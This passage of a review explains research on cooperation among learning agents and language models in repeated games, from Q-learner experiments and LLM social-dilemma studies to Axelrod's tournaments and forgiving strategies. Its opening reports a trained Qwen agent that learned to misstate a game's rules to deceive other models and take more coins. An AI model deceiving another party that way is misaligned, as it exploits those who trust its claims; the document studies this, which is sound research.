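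They also trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to play Trust-and-Split against models that didn't learn. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Qwen began to gain at the other model's expense after about 150 training steps, and the gap kept growing. They did only one run against GPT-5 nano because access to it was slow and costly. Three runs against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model with published weights, gave the same result after about 50 steps.

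The Qwen agent had learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for instance, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other agent should ask for fewer. Both OpenAI models went along with such claims. GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that the Qwen agent was lying.

The agent lied here, although the agents in self-play had been honest, probably because a lie helps only if the co-player acts on it, and a greedy copy proposes taking all the coins whatever message it receives. Independent learning is designed to find the highest-reward reply, which against a fixed, credulous model can be a lie. Neither of the deceived models was among OpenAI's strongest, and both ran at a low reasoning setting, so the result doesn't show that the best models of late 2026 would accept the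 false claim that scissors beat rock.

### When simple learners do cooperate

Independent learning doesn't always lead to defection. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied when Q-learners cooperate and compared them with people. They used twelve versions of the repeated game, with T fixed at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the continuation probability. For each version, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners that remember one round, normally stopping once neither strategy had changed for 100 million rounds. The human data come from laboratory experiments, including new ones with 240 participants.

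The table shows how often each group cooperated, with people first and algorithms second.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.5** | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| **δ = 0.75** | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| **δ = 0.95** | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms almost never did, even though grim trigger can sustain cooperation at that R whenever δ is above 0.4. These algorithms can therefore fail to learn to cooperate even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. However, the people had a lifetime of practice before the experiment, and the algorithms had none.

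More exploration increases cooperation only where cooperation is already attractive. Kasberger and colleagues raised the expected number of times an algorithm would randomly try each move in each situation from 20 to 1,000. At δ = 0.95, the algorithms then cooperated 85% of the time with R = 40 and 91% with R = 48, slightly more than people. With R = 32, their cooperation fell from 38% to 8%.

Some of the cooperation counted in these figures is fragile. People mostly relied on tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but many of the algorithms learned to cooperate only when both players had defected in the previous round, a strategy Kasberger and colleagues call "win-shift, lose-shift". Two copies of it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It is also exploitable. At R = 48, a player who always defects averages 37.5 against it, more than the 36.5 that another copy averages.

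The strategy can arise through a coincidence of timing. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the move it just made, so if two players keep defecting, their estimates for defection can fall below their old, untested estimates for cooperation. If both then switch to cooperation at about the same time, both earn R and keep cooperating. An algorithm that also updated its estimate for the move it didn't make would be less likely to develop this pattern. The starting estimates also matter, and *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) uses them to prove that learners with one round of memory can reach cooperation.

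Changing partners reduced cooperation further. When Kasberger and colleagues repeatedly re-paired ten Q-learners at random, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Wolfe and Plotkin, however, found that cooperation could recover in a population of 2,500 agents that learned at different speeds. The fast learners soon defected, but some slow ones remained responsive to their partners' moves, which eventually made it profitable for the rest to cooperate again. The population settled near generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after a partner cooperates and sometimes does so after a partner defects. Small random disturbances to the updates had a similar effect in a large population, but a single pair of learners with the same disturbances still ended in mutual defection. The model gives its agents the exact change of strategy that would raise their payoff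 fastest, whereas real learners have to estimate it from play.

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two Q-learners sustained a high level of cooperation if they retained past experience well and weighted future rewards heavily. Otherwise they came to tolerate each other's defections, and cooperation broke down.

The size of the payoffs can decide the outcome as well. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied learners that never stop exploring, and so never settle on one strategy for good. They asked which of two patterns is harder to upset: constant defection, or a forgiving strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move. If ε is the share of moves chosen at random, their formula predicts that cooperation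 takes up more of the time when δ exceeds

2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]).

With the standard payoffs and very little exploration, the threshold is 6/4, or 1.5. Since δ can't exceed 1, no value of δ is high enough for cooperation. Raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to about 0.67, or 0.85 if a tenth of the moves are random. The formula is an unproven rule of thumb, but it did well in simulations of 13,680 combinations of settings, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess gets at most 0.5. It doesn't cover learners whose exploration fades away, like those Kasberger and colleagues studied.

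Vassiliades and Christodoulou used a computer search to find payoffs that would make their failing Q-learners cooperate. One set it found was T = 6.37, R = 3.01, P = −41.04 and S = −44.05, and with these numbers the agents were cooperating almost all the time within 1,000 rounds. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but an agent gains only about 3 points by defecting, whereas mutual defection leaves it about 44 points worse off than mutual cooperation. Vassiliades and Christodoulou treat the numbers as signals inside the agent, so a developer could use them in training without changing what the players actually win or lose.

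## How current language models behave in social dilemmas

Language models often cooperate before anyone trains them on a game, and Piche and colleagues found that independent learning erodes this cooperation. But most users give instructions to a released model without training it, so it matters how released models behave in a social dilemma and what changes their behavior.

Early studies mostly found that language models cooperated. *Nicer than humans* (Fontana et al., 2025) found that some models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma more often than people do. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) also found cooperation in short repeated games, though the models often became unforgiving once a co-player had defected. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

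### Reasoning before the choice

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that these models tend to cooperate less.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points, and the organiser doubles whatever they contribute. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When it had to write out its reasoning first, cooperation had dropped sharply once the reasoning reached five or six steps, and with fifteen steps it contributed only 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and answer again cut cooperation by 58%.

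They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round, without and with reasoning.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
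| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / R1** | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on** | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in their training, so the gap between them may not come from reasoning alone. In the two comparisons that kept the model the same, written steps cut GPT-4o's cooperation by about two-thirds, while extended thinking barely changed Claude's choices. DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma without explicit reasoning.

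Defection is the dominant move in a single round if a model's only goal is to maximize its own points, so repeated games are a fairer test. Li and Shirado ran groups of four through ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%, and the group's overall cooperation ended below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

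o1 was also less willing to give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else, doing so in 59% of trials compared with 98% for GPT-4o. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the non-reasoning versions in some games and less in others.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer game with more ways to respond to a free rider. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model first choose between two groups, one of which lets its members reward and punish each other. Every agent then has 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the organiser multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares them out. Each agent gets another 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of the group with rewards and punishments can spend one token to give another member one or take three away. Everyone ends a round with 52 tokens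 if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

The four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment that inspired the design. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens here but had nearly always defected in Li and Shirado's single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model's behavior in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

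The results for o3-mini don't fully fit the study's title. Its contributions rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. But at the high setting each agent earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Contributions of that size should have brought each agent about 47.5. Punishment explains the shortfall, because each token spent on it destroys four in total, whereas rewards only move tokens between agents.

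The newest models in these two studies date from early 2025. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, finds that more recent models also defect in single-round games.

### Instructed self-interest and disposition

Models that reason may defect because reasoning helps them find the dominant move, or because the researchers told them to maximise their own points. In the second case they are following an instruction, which a user can change, and their defection reveals little about them. If they defect without such an instruction, the cause is a disposition, and a developer may have to change the training.

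The prompts in both 2025 studies state no goal, so obedience to a stated goal doesn't explain the models' behavior. Li and Shirado described the payoffs, told the models that preferable strategies and future interaction were uncertain, and asked for a choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also showed each agent its running total and past rank, and asked it to reason deeply about the best strategy, which could well suggest a competition.

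The goal seems to have come from the models themselves. In one of GPT-4o's five-step chains, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. An o1-mini agent in the longer game wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in that study, also gave its own payoff as a reason to contribute all 20 tokens. It wrote that this would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own, and might earn it rewards. Without rewards, its own earnings would actually fall, because a contributor in a group of seven gets back only about 4.6 of the 20 tokens.

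These two agents' explanations described the same goal but different ways to reach it. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, and other agents gave different reasons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the agents' explanations. Agents whose groups became more cooperative cited the aim of fostering cooperation 63 percentage points more often than agents whose groups drifted into defection.

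Telling models to be selfish doesn't reliably make them defect either. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models to choose "ONLY to maximize" their total points over 100 rounds. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time, and Gemma and Falcon did so in more than 87% of rounds, whether their partner stayed the same or supposedly changed. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. This is weak evidence, since the prompt lists the cooperative option first and the models are old and small, but it is consistent with how Fish and colleagues' profit-maximising pricing agents behaved.

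The same instruction can therefore favor defection in a single round and cooperation in a long game. To separate a model's disposition from the effect of the instruction, researchers would have to run the same game with and without a stated goal.

### How much of the past an agent can see

Language models choose based on the text in front of them, so a longer record of play can change their choice. In this they differ from the players assumed in game theory, who can always ignore information they don't need and so should not be harmed by extra memory.

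*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to give money to another, the money grows, and the recipient decides whether to return a share. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to claim slightly less than the other. Each model played against copies of itself. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term reward and said that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

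Most models defected most of the time when they could not see any earlier rounds. Seeing even one round could greatly increase cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, contributed to the public good 3% of the time with no history and 100% of the time when it could see the previous round. But beyond two rounds, more history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed above 90% in the other ten.

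| Cooperation with this many past rounds visible | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, trust** | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust** | 98% | 90% | 98% |
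| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma** | 89% | 35% | 8% |

Every model was affected in at least one of the four games. GPT-OSS-120B did not change its behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it almost stopped contributing in the public goods game. A developer who tested it only on the Prisoner's Dilemma would have missed this.

An agent that sees only the last two rounds is forced to forgive, because a defection drops out of its prompt after two more rounds. If the agent sees 80 rounds, a single defection stays in the prompt for 80 rounds, along with the retaliation it set off. The agent's behavior then comes to resemble grim trigger, a strategy that Hilbe and colleagues found ends in mutual defection when players sometimes make mistakes. When Liu and colleagues paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80, those that saw 80 cooperated less. The gap was 28 percentage points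 for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game.

To test whether the content of the record mattered and not just its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models they tested then cooperated substantially more in the trust game, which rules out the idea that long prompts simply confuse them. But the models weren't necessarily being unreasonable, because tit-for-tat players would also cooperate more if someone erased their co-player's defections.

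The models were also tested without writing out any reasoning. With 80 rounds of visible history, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, compared with 7% when it reasoned. This is the study's most dramatic result, but the comparison uses only the game in which each model's performance suffered most. The earnings are more mixed. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's payoff in the trust game still fell from 9.9 to 4.4 as visible history grew from two rounds to 80, on a scale where full cooperation earns 10. Gemma-3-12B did worse without reasoning in the public goods game, where at 80 rounds it earned exactly the payoff for universal defection.

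Models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term gains and future rounds in their reasoning. To test whether such forward-looking reasoning helps cause cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, one of the models whose cooperation declined in every game, on examples of it from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

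The transfer to other games is impressive, but Mistral may have learned to cooperate whatever the other player does. The researchers selected the training examples only for their style of reasoning, yet 98% of them ended in a decision to cooperate. Games between copies of the model can't show whether it is cooperating unconditionally or using good judgement, but a game against a defector could.

### The same models at three stages of training

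Many of the same researchers later studied when in training this sensitivity to history appears. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages of training. The first is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The second has also trained on demonstrations of good answers, and the third has trained further on human preferences or on rewards. The 21 checkpoints, or saved versions, have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

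Copies of each checkpoint played seven games for 200 rounds and could see either the previous two or the previous 40 rounds. The games were the public goods game, the trust game, the traveler's game, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared resource that players can overuse, a dilemma in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, and a joint project that yields a benefit only if enough players join. The researchers tried 84 payoff settings and ran each five times. In the prompts, they told agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run points.

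Showing models 40 rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models trained on demonstrations, and 11 points in models that then received preference or reward training. These averages exclude the traveler's dilemma, which has many possible claims and no single cooperative move. Cooperation fell in all 14 of the later checkpoints but rose slightly in five of the seven base models. Most of the change appears after demonstration training. Preference or reward training adds a further drop of less than 3 points on average, which could be zero given that there are only seven families. InternLM2 shows the opposite pattern, with cooperation falling by nearly 8 points in its base model and by less than 3 in its later versions.

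With 40 rounds visible, base models cooperated 54% of the time in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 14% after training on demonstrations and 10% after preference or reward training. The base models may have been choosing at random, since their rate was close to half and barely changed with the payoffs. The drop therefore may not mean that post-training, the stages after a model's initial training, makes models worse at cooperating. The table helps to check this by showing results for individual models. Each pair of numbers gives the cooperation rate when a donation is worth 2.4 times what the donor gives up to the other two players combined, and then when it is worth only 1.1 times what the donor gives up.

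| Family | Base model | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|
| **Nemotron (Qwen3 base)** | 1% / 1% | 3% / 3% |
| **OLMo-3** | 2% / 1% | 2% / 0% |
| **InternLM2** | 43% / 43% | 41% / 33% |
| **Zephyr (Mistral base)** | 47% / 47% | 19% / 12% |
| **Tülu 3 (Llama-3.1 base)** | 91% / 93% | 7% / 5% |
| **DeepSeekMath** | 96% / 96% | 6% / 4% |
| **SmolLM2** | 100% / 100% | 3% / 4% |

Only two base models, those of InternLM2 and Zephyr, cooperate about half the time. Of the other five, two almost always defect and three almost always cooperate, so the average cooperation rate of 54% describes none of these five well. The payoffs hardly affect them, although the Llama base model's cooperation rate drops to 81% at one payoff setting between these two.

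The habits may have little to do with cooperation. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative option at least 99% of the time in the public goods, shared-resource, volunteer and joint-project games too, but made nearly the lowest possible claims in the traveler's dilemma. In the memory-curse study, contributing to the public good was labeled A0, and the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma was labeled A3. If CoopShift used similar labels, a model that always picked the first option would produce this pattern.

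A model whose cooperation rate is stuck at 100% or 1% can't lose much cooperation when it is shown more history, so some of the base models' stability in the main result is probably a failure to respond to the prompt. That can't explain all of it, since cooperation fell by 6 and 8 points in the Qwen3 and InternLM2 base models. Still, the evidence is consistent with post-training making models respond to past play, much of which is defection.

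The agents paid attention but still played poorly. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger can sustain full cooperation whenever the continuation probability is at least the cost of a donation divided by its total benefit to the others. This threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, in the hardest setting, and the prompts gave a continuation probability of 0.99. Agents told to maximise their long-run points could therefore have earned more by cooperating with each other in every setting. Defection may have been each agent's best reply once its co-players were defecting, but as a group the agents failed to do what their instructions asked.

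Another test suggests that the prospect of future rounds often has little effect on models' decisions. Liu and colleagues gave the checkpoints identical records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. A player who contributes only to protect later gains should stop in the last round. In the public goods game, average cooperation was 73.7% in the last round and 73.2% when the game would probably continue. In the shared-resource game, however, the checkpoints showed 15 points more restraint when another round was likely, and those with preference or reward training showed 25 points more.

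Single-round tests can wrongly predict which models will cooperate more in repeated games. Models with preference or reward training contributed about 9 points more than those with only demonstration training in a single round of the public goods game, but about 1 point less in the repeated version. In the volunteer game, they were about 3 points ahead in a single round but 7 points behind in the repeated version.

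Whether training raises or lowers cooperation also depends on the model family and the kind of training. In the repeated public goods game, Zephyr's cooperation rose from 48% in the base model to 89% after preference training, while DeepSeekMath's fell from 99% to 4%. Liu and colleagues tested the Nemotron family across four further training stages and found that reinforcement learning for instruction following raised average cooperation by 14.5 points when 40 rounds were visible. The same stage made the model almost insensitive to payoffs, so it cooperated more but was no better at judging when to cooperate.

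### Moral framing

The games so far use bare points and labels, but real users rarely describe their dilemmas that way. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) presents MoralSim, a framework that keeps the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game but sets them in stories. In one story, two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In another, two rival companies choose whether to train language models on data that violates users' privacy. In the third, two makers of a household cleaner can cut costs by harming the environment.

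In the privacy story, for example, two companies compete for 100 new users. If both respect privacy, they split the users evenly. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both violate it, the resulting scandal cuts the number of new users to 60, which they split evenly. This gives T = 75, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 25, an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation also protects people outside the game.

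Backmann and colleagues tested nine models without giving them any goal. Each model played against one co-player that always cooperated and another that always defected. The table shows how much the models cooperated on average, counting partial contributions in the public goods game.

| | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 33% | 76% |
| **GPT-4o** | 20% | 68% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34% | 56% |
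| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 20% | 49% |
| **o3-mini** | 20% | 47% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 6% | 23% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 1% | 15% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 8% |

Moral framing raised cooperation in every model, by 8 to 48 points, and lowered the models' earnings. Rephrasing the prompts in two of the set-ups had a much smaller effect, changing the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by about 2 points on average.

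GPT-4o cooperated in 20% of the neutral games, compared with 95% in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma. One experiment repeats the game against fixed co-players and the other asks for a single choice, so neither figure shows how cooperative the model is in general. Reasoning models were not consistently less cooperative here. The two least cooperative models were reasoning models, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which answered without a separate reasoning stage.

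A high score in this test isn't always desirable. Half of the games were against a co-player that always defected, so an agent playing tit-for-tat would score only slightly above 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 76%, so even if it always cooperated with the cooperative co-player, it must have cooperated with the defector more than half the time, which makes it exploitable. Backmann and colleagues call this number a morality score. Keeping a promise to someone who has broken theirs may be admirable, but it leaves the agent's user worse off. Of the nine models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its co-player's previous move most closely.

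All nine models cooperated less in simulations that would end early if an agent's earnings fell below a threshold.

Cooperation also varied with the story. For most models, it was highest in the contract story, where cheating hurts only the other player, and lowest in the privacy story, where cheating hurts users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models were responding to the relationship between the players, who are partners in the contract story and competitors in the privacy story.

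## Strategies that repay cooperation and punish defection

GPT-4o-mini cooperated with co-players that always defected, while Qwen3-235B defected against co-players that always cooperated. An agent can avoid both mistakes only if its moves depend on what the co-player does. Tit-for-tat does this by repaying cooperation and punishing defection one round later. Much of its fame comes from two computer tournaments.

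### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament. Fourteen programs, mostly written by game theory experts, each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the highest total score won. Steady mutual cooperation would earn each player 600 points in a game, and steady mutual defection would earn 200. Tit-for-tat came first, averaging 504 points per game.

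The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its co-player in a game, because it defects only after the co-player has. It won the tournament because both players tended to score well in its games. Against a program called Downing, for example, it scored 597 points, while one of the other nice programs scored 194.

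*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes Axelrod's second tournament, whose 62 entrants saw the results of the first before writing their programs. Axelrod also stopped telling them how long the games would be. Tit-for-tat won again. He credited its success to five properties: it is nice, retaliates, forgives, doesn't try to beat its co-player, and is simple enough for others to understand.

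No strategy is best against every set of opponents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the other programs all ignored past moves, constant defection would win. Critics have therefore asked how much tit-for-tat's success depended on the programs it met and the tournament's format.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reused the scores from Axelrod's first tournament but split the programs into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going through to a final. Across all possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a program labeled T&C and 25% for one labeled S&R. This is less damaging to tit-for-tat than it looks, because the new format seems to have rewarded programs for exploiting a known last round, which Axelrod had already removed from his second tournament. T&C and S&R each earned 600 points against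 tit-for-tat, which earned 595, exactly the scores that result if a program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament's programs 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced a different winner. Programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

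When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to this field, tit-for-tat still won 61% to 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many they added. In their tournament of 272 strategies, however, strategies trained by computer search took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies in which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repetitions. The winners of the 272-strategy tournament cooperated with each other but appeared to exploit weaker programs, so a high rank isn't quite what developers of cooperative agents want.

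### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

In Axelrod's tournaments every program made the move it intended. Real agents sometimes misread a move or make the wrong one. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each slip with a small probability ε in every round. At any time they are in one of three patterns:

- **Both cooperate.** A slip by either player starts them taking turns defecting.
- **They take turns defecting.** One player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the first slips, both defect from then on. If the second slips, both cooperate.
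- **Both defect.** A slip by either player starts them taking turns again.

The players leave mutual cooperation with probability 2ε per round, but when they are taking turns defecting, they return to mutual cooperation with probability only ε. In the long run they therefore spend twice as much time taking turns as cooperating, and by the same reasoning twice as much time taking turns as in mutual defection. That means a quarter of the time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half taking turns, which makes all four outcomes of a round equally common. Their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 without mistakes. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in a long enough game, because the players also need a mistake to escape from a bad pattern.

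Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, gives a more general formula. If a player cooperates with probability p after the co-player cooperates and q after the co-player defects, two copies of it will cooperate in a share

q/(1 − p + q)

of rounds in the long run. For tit-for-tat with slips, p = 1 − ε and q = ε, so the share is one half for any ε.

When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves in the second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's program, which has special rules for escaping alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

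### How much to forgive

Sigmund's formula also implies that players will cooperate more often if q, the probability of cooperating after a defection, is raised. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1/3 and players slip in 1% of their moves, two copies cooperate about 97% of the time and receive an average payoff of about 2.97 per round.

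Too much forgiveness would make defection profitable, and there are two ways a co-player might take advantage. The first is to defect once and then cooperate. This gains T − R = 2 immediately and loses R − S = 3 in the next round if the agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. The defection gains nothing as long as q is at most 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The other way is to defect in every round, which earns an average of qT + (1 − q)P = 1 + 4q. That is no better than the 3 points from cooperating as long as q is at most 1/2. The most generous safe probability is the smaller of the two limits:

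min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

If an agent forgives exactly 1/3 of defections, a single defection against it breaks even, so it should forgive slightly less often to discourage defection. The formula also assumes that the game continues indefinitely. If each round has only a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the limit falls to about 0.26, because the game may end before the defector is punished.

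Win-stay, lose-shift handles accidental defections better than tit-for-tat, but in a different way. A player repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and switches otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, it earns 5 and so defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

| | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | Win-stay, lose-shift |
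|---|---|---|---|
| **Average payoff against a copy, with very rare slips** | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| **Rounds from a slip until both cooperate again** | needs another slip | 3 on average | 2 |
| **Own average payoff against a constant defector** | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| **The defector's average payoff** | 1 | 2.33 | 3 |

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers fastest but is also the easiest to exploit. Against a constant defector, it cooperates every other round, so the defector earns as much on average as a cooperator would. It also doesn't deter a single defection at these payoffs. The defector gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, with more of it in the first round. If R were 4 instead of 3, defecting would leave the defector 2 points worse off.

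Win-stay, lose-shift has one advantage over generous tit-for-tat. It stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and leaving a population open to defectors, because if it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that it did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolving populations. But according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, it is stable only when both players move at the same time, and negotiating agents usually take turns. Generous tit-for-tat seems the safer choice at the standard payoffs.

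### Games with no button marked "cooperate"

To use any of these strategies, an agent must be able to tell which move is cooperation. In most real tasks, cooperating takes a long series of actions, and there may be many equally good ways to do it. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat for games like these.

They tested it in two games. In Coins, two players move around a 5 × 5 board on which colored coins appear. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The second game is a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores.

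The agent works as follows:

1. **Learn two policies.** In one round of self-play, each player's reward is its own points, which produces a selfish policy. In another, each player's reward is the sum of both players' points, which produces a cooperative one. In Coins, the selfish policy takes every coin and the cooperative policy takes only its own color. In Pong, cooperative players gently hit the ball back and forth.
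2. **Measure what the co-player gains.** The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the co-player departs from what that policy would do, the agent simulates many continuations of the game from the actual move and many from the cooperative one. The difference in the co-player's average reward is its "debit".
3. **Keep a running total.** The agent continues to cooperate while the sum of the debits stays below a threshold.
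4. **Punish for long enough.** Once the total crosses the threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k turns. It chooses k by simulation so that the co-player loses more than it gained, by a set margin. It then clears the total and returns to cooperation.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with mutual cooperation, the co-player gains 2 points by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment therefore only cancels the gain, which is the weakness of win-stay, lose-shift. This agent would punish for k turns, where k is at least 2. Unlike tit-for-tat, it then resumes cooperation whatever the co-player did during the punishment.

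Lerer and Peysakhovich played the agent against other strategies 1,000 times per pairing. One was a version of grim trigger that switches permanently to selfish play as soon as the co-player makes a move the cooperative policy wouldn't make. Each cell in the table lists the number for Coins first, then the number for Pong.

| | Score against a copy | Score against a selfish player, relative to a selfish agent's | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of always being selfish |
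|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperative** | 68 / −1 | −58 / −18 | −41 / −14 |
| **Always selfish** | 2 / −7 | 0 / 0 | −58 / −19 |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 / −7 | 0 / 0 | −59 / −18 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | 63 / −2 | −16 / −1 | 33 / 2.5 |

Only Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger scores almost the same as constant selfishness because it treats a harmless detour on the way to a coin as a defection. Their agent checks whether the detour benefited its partner and usually finds that it didn't. It still loses 16 points to a selfish player in Coins because it tries cooperating again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last.

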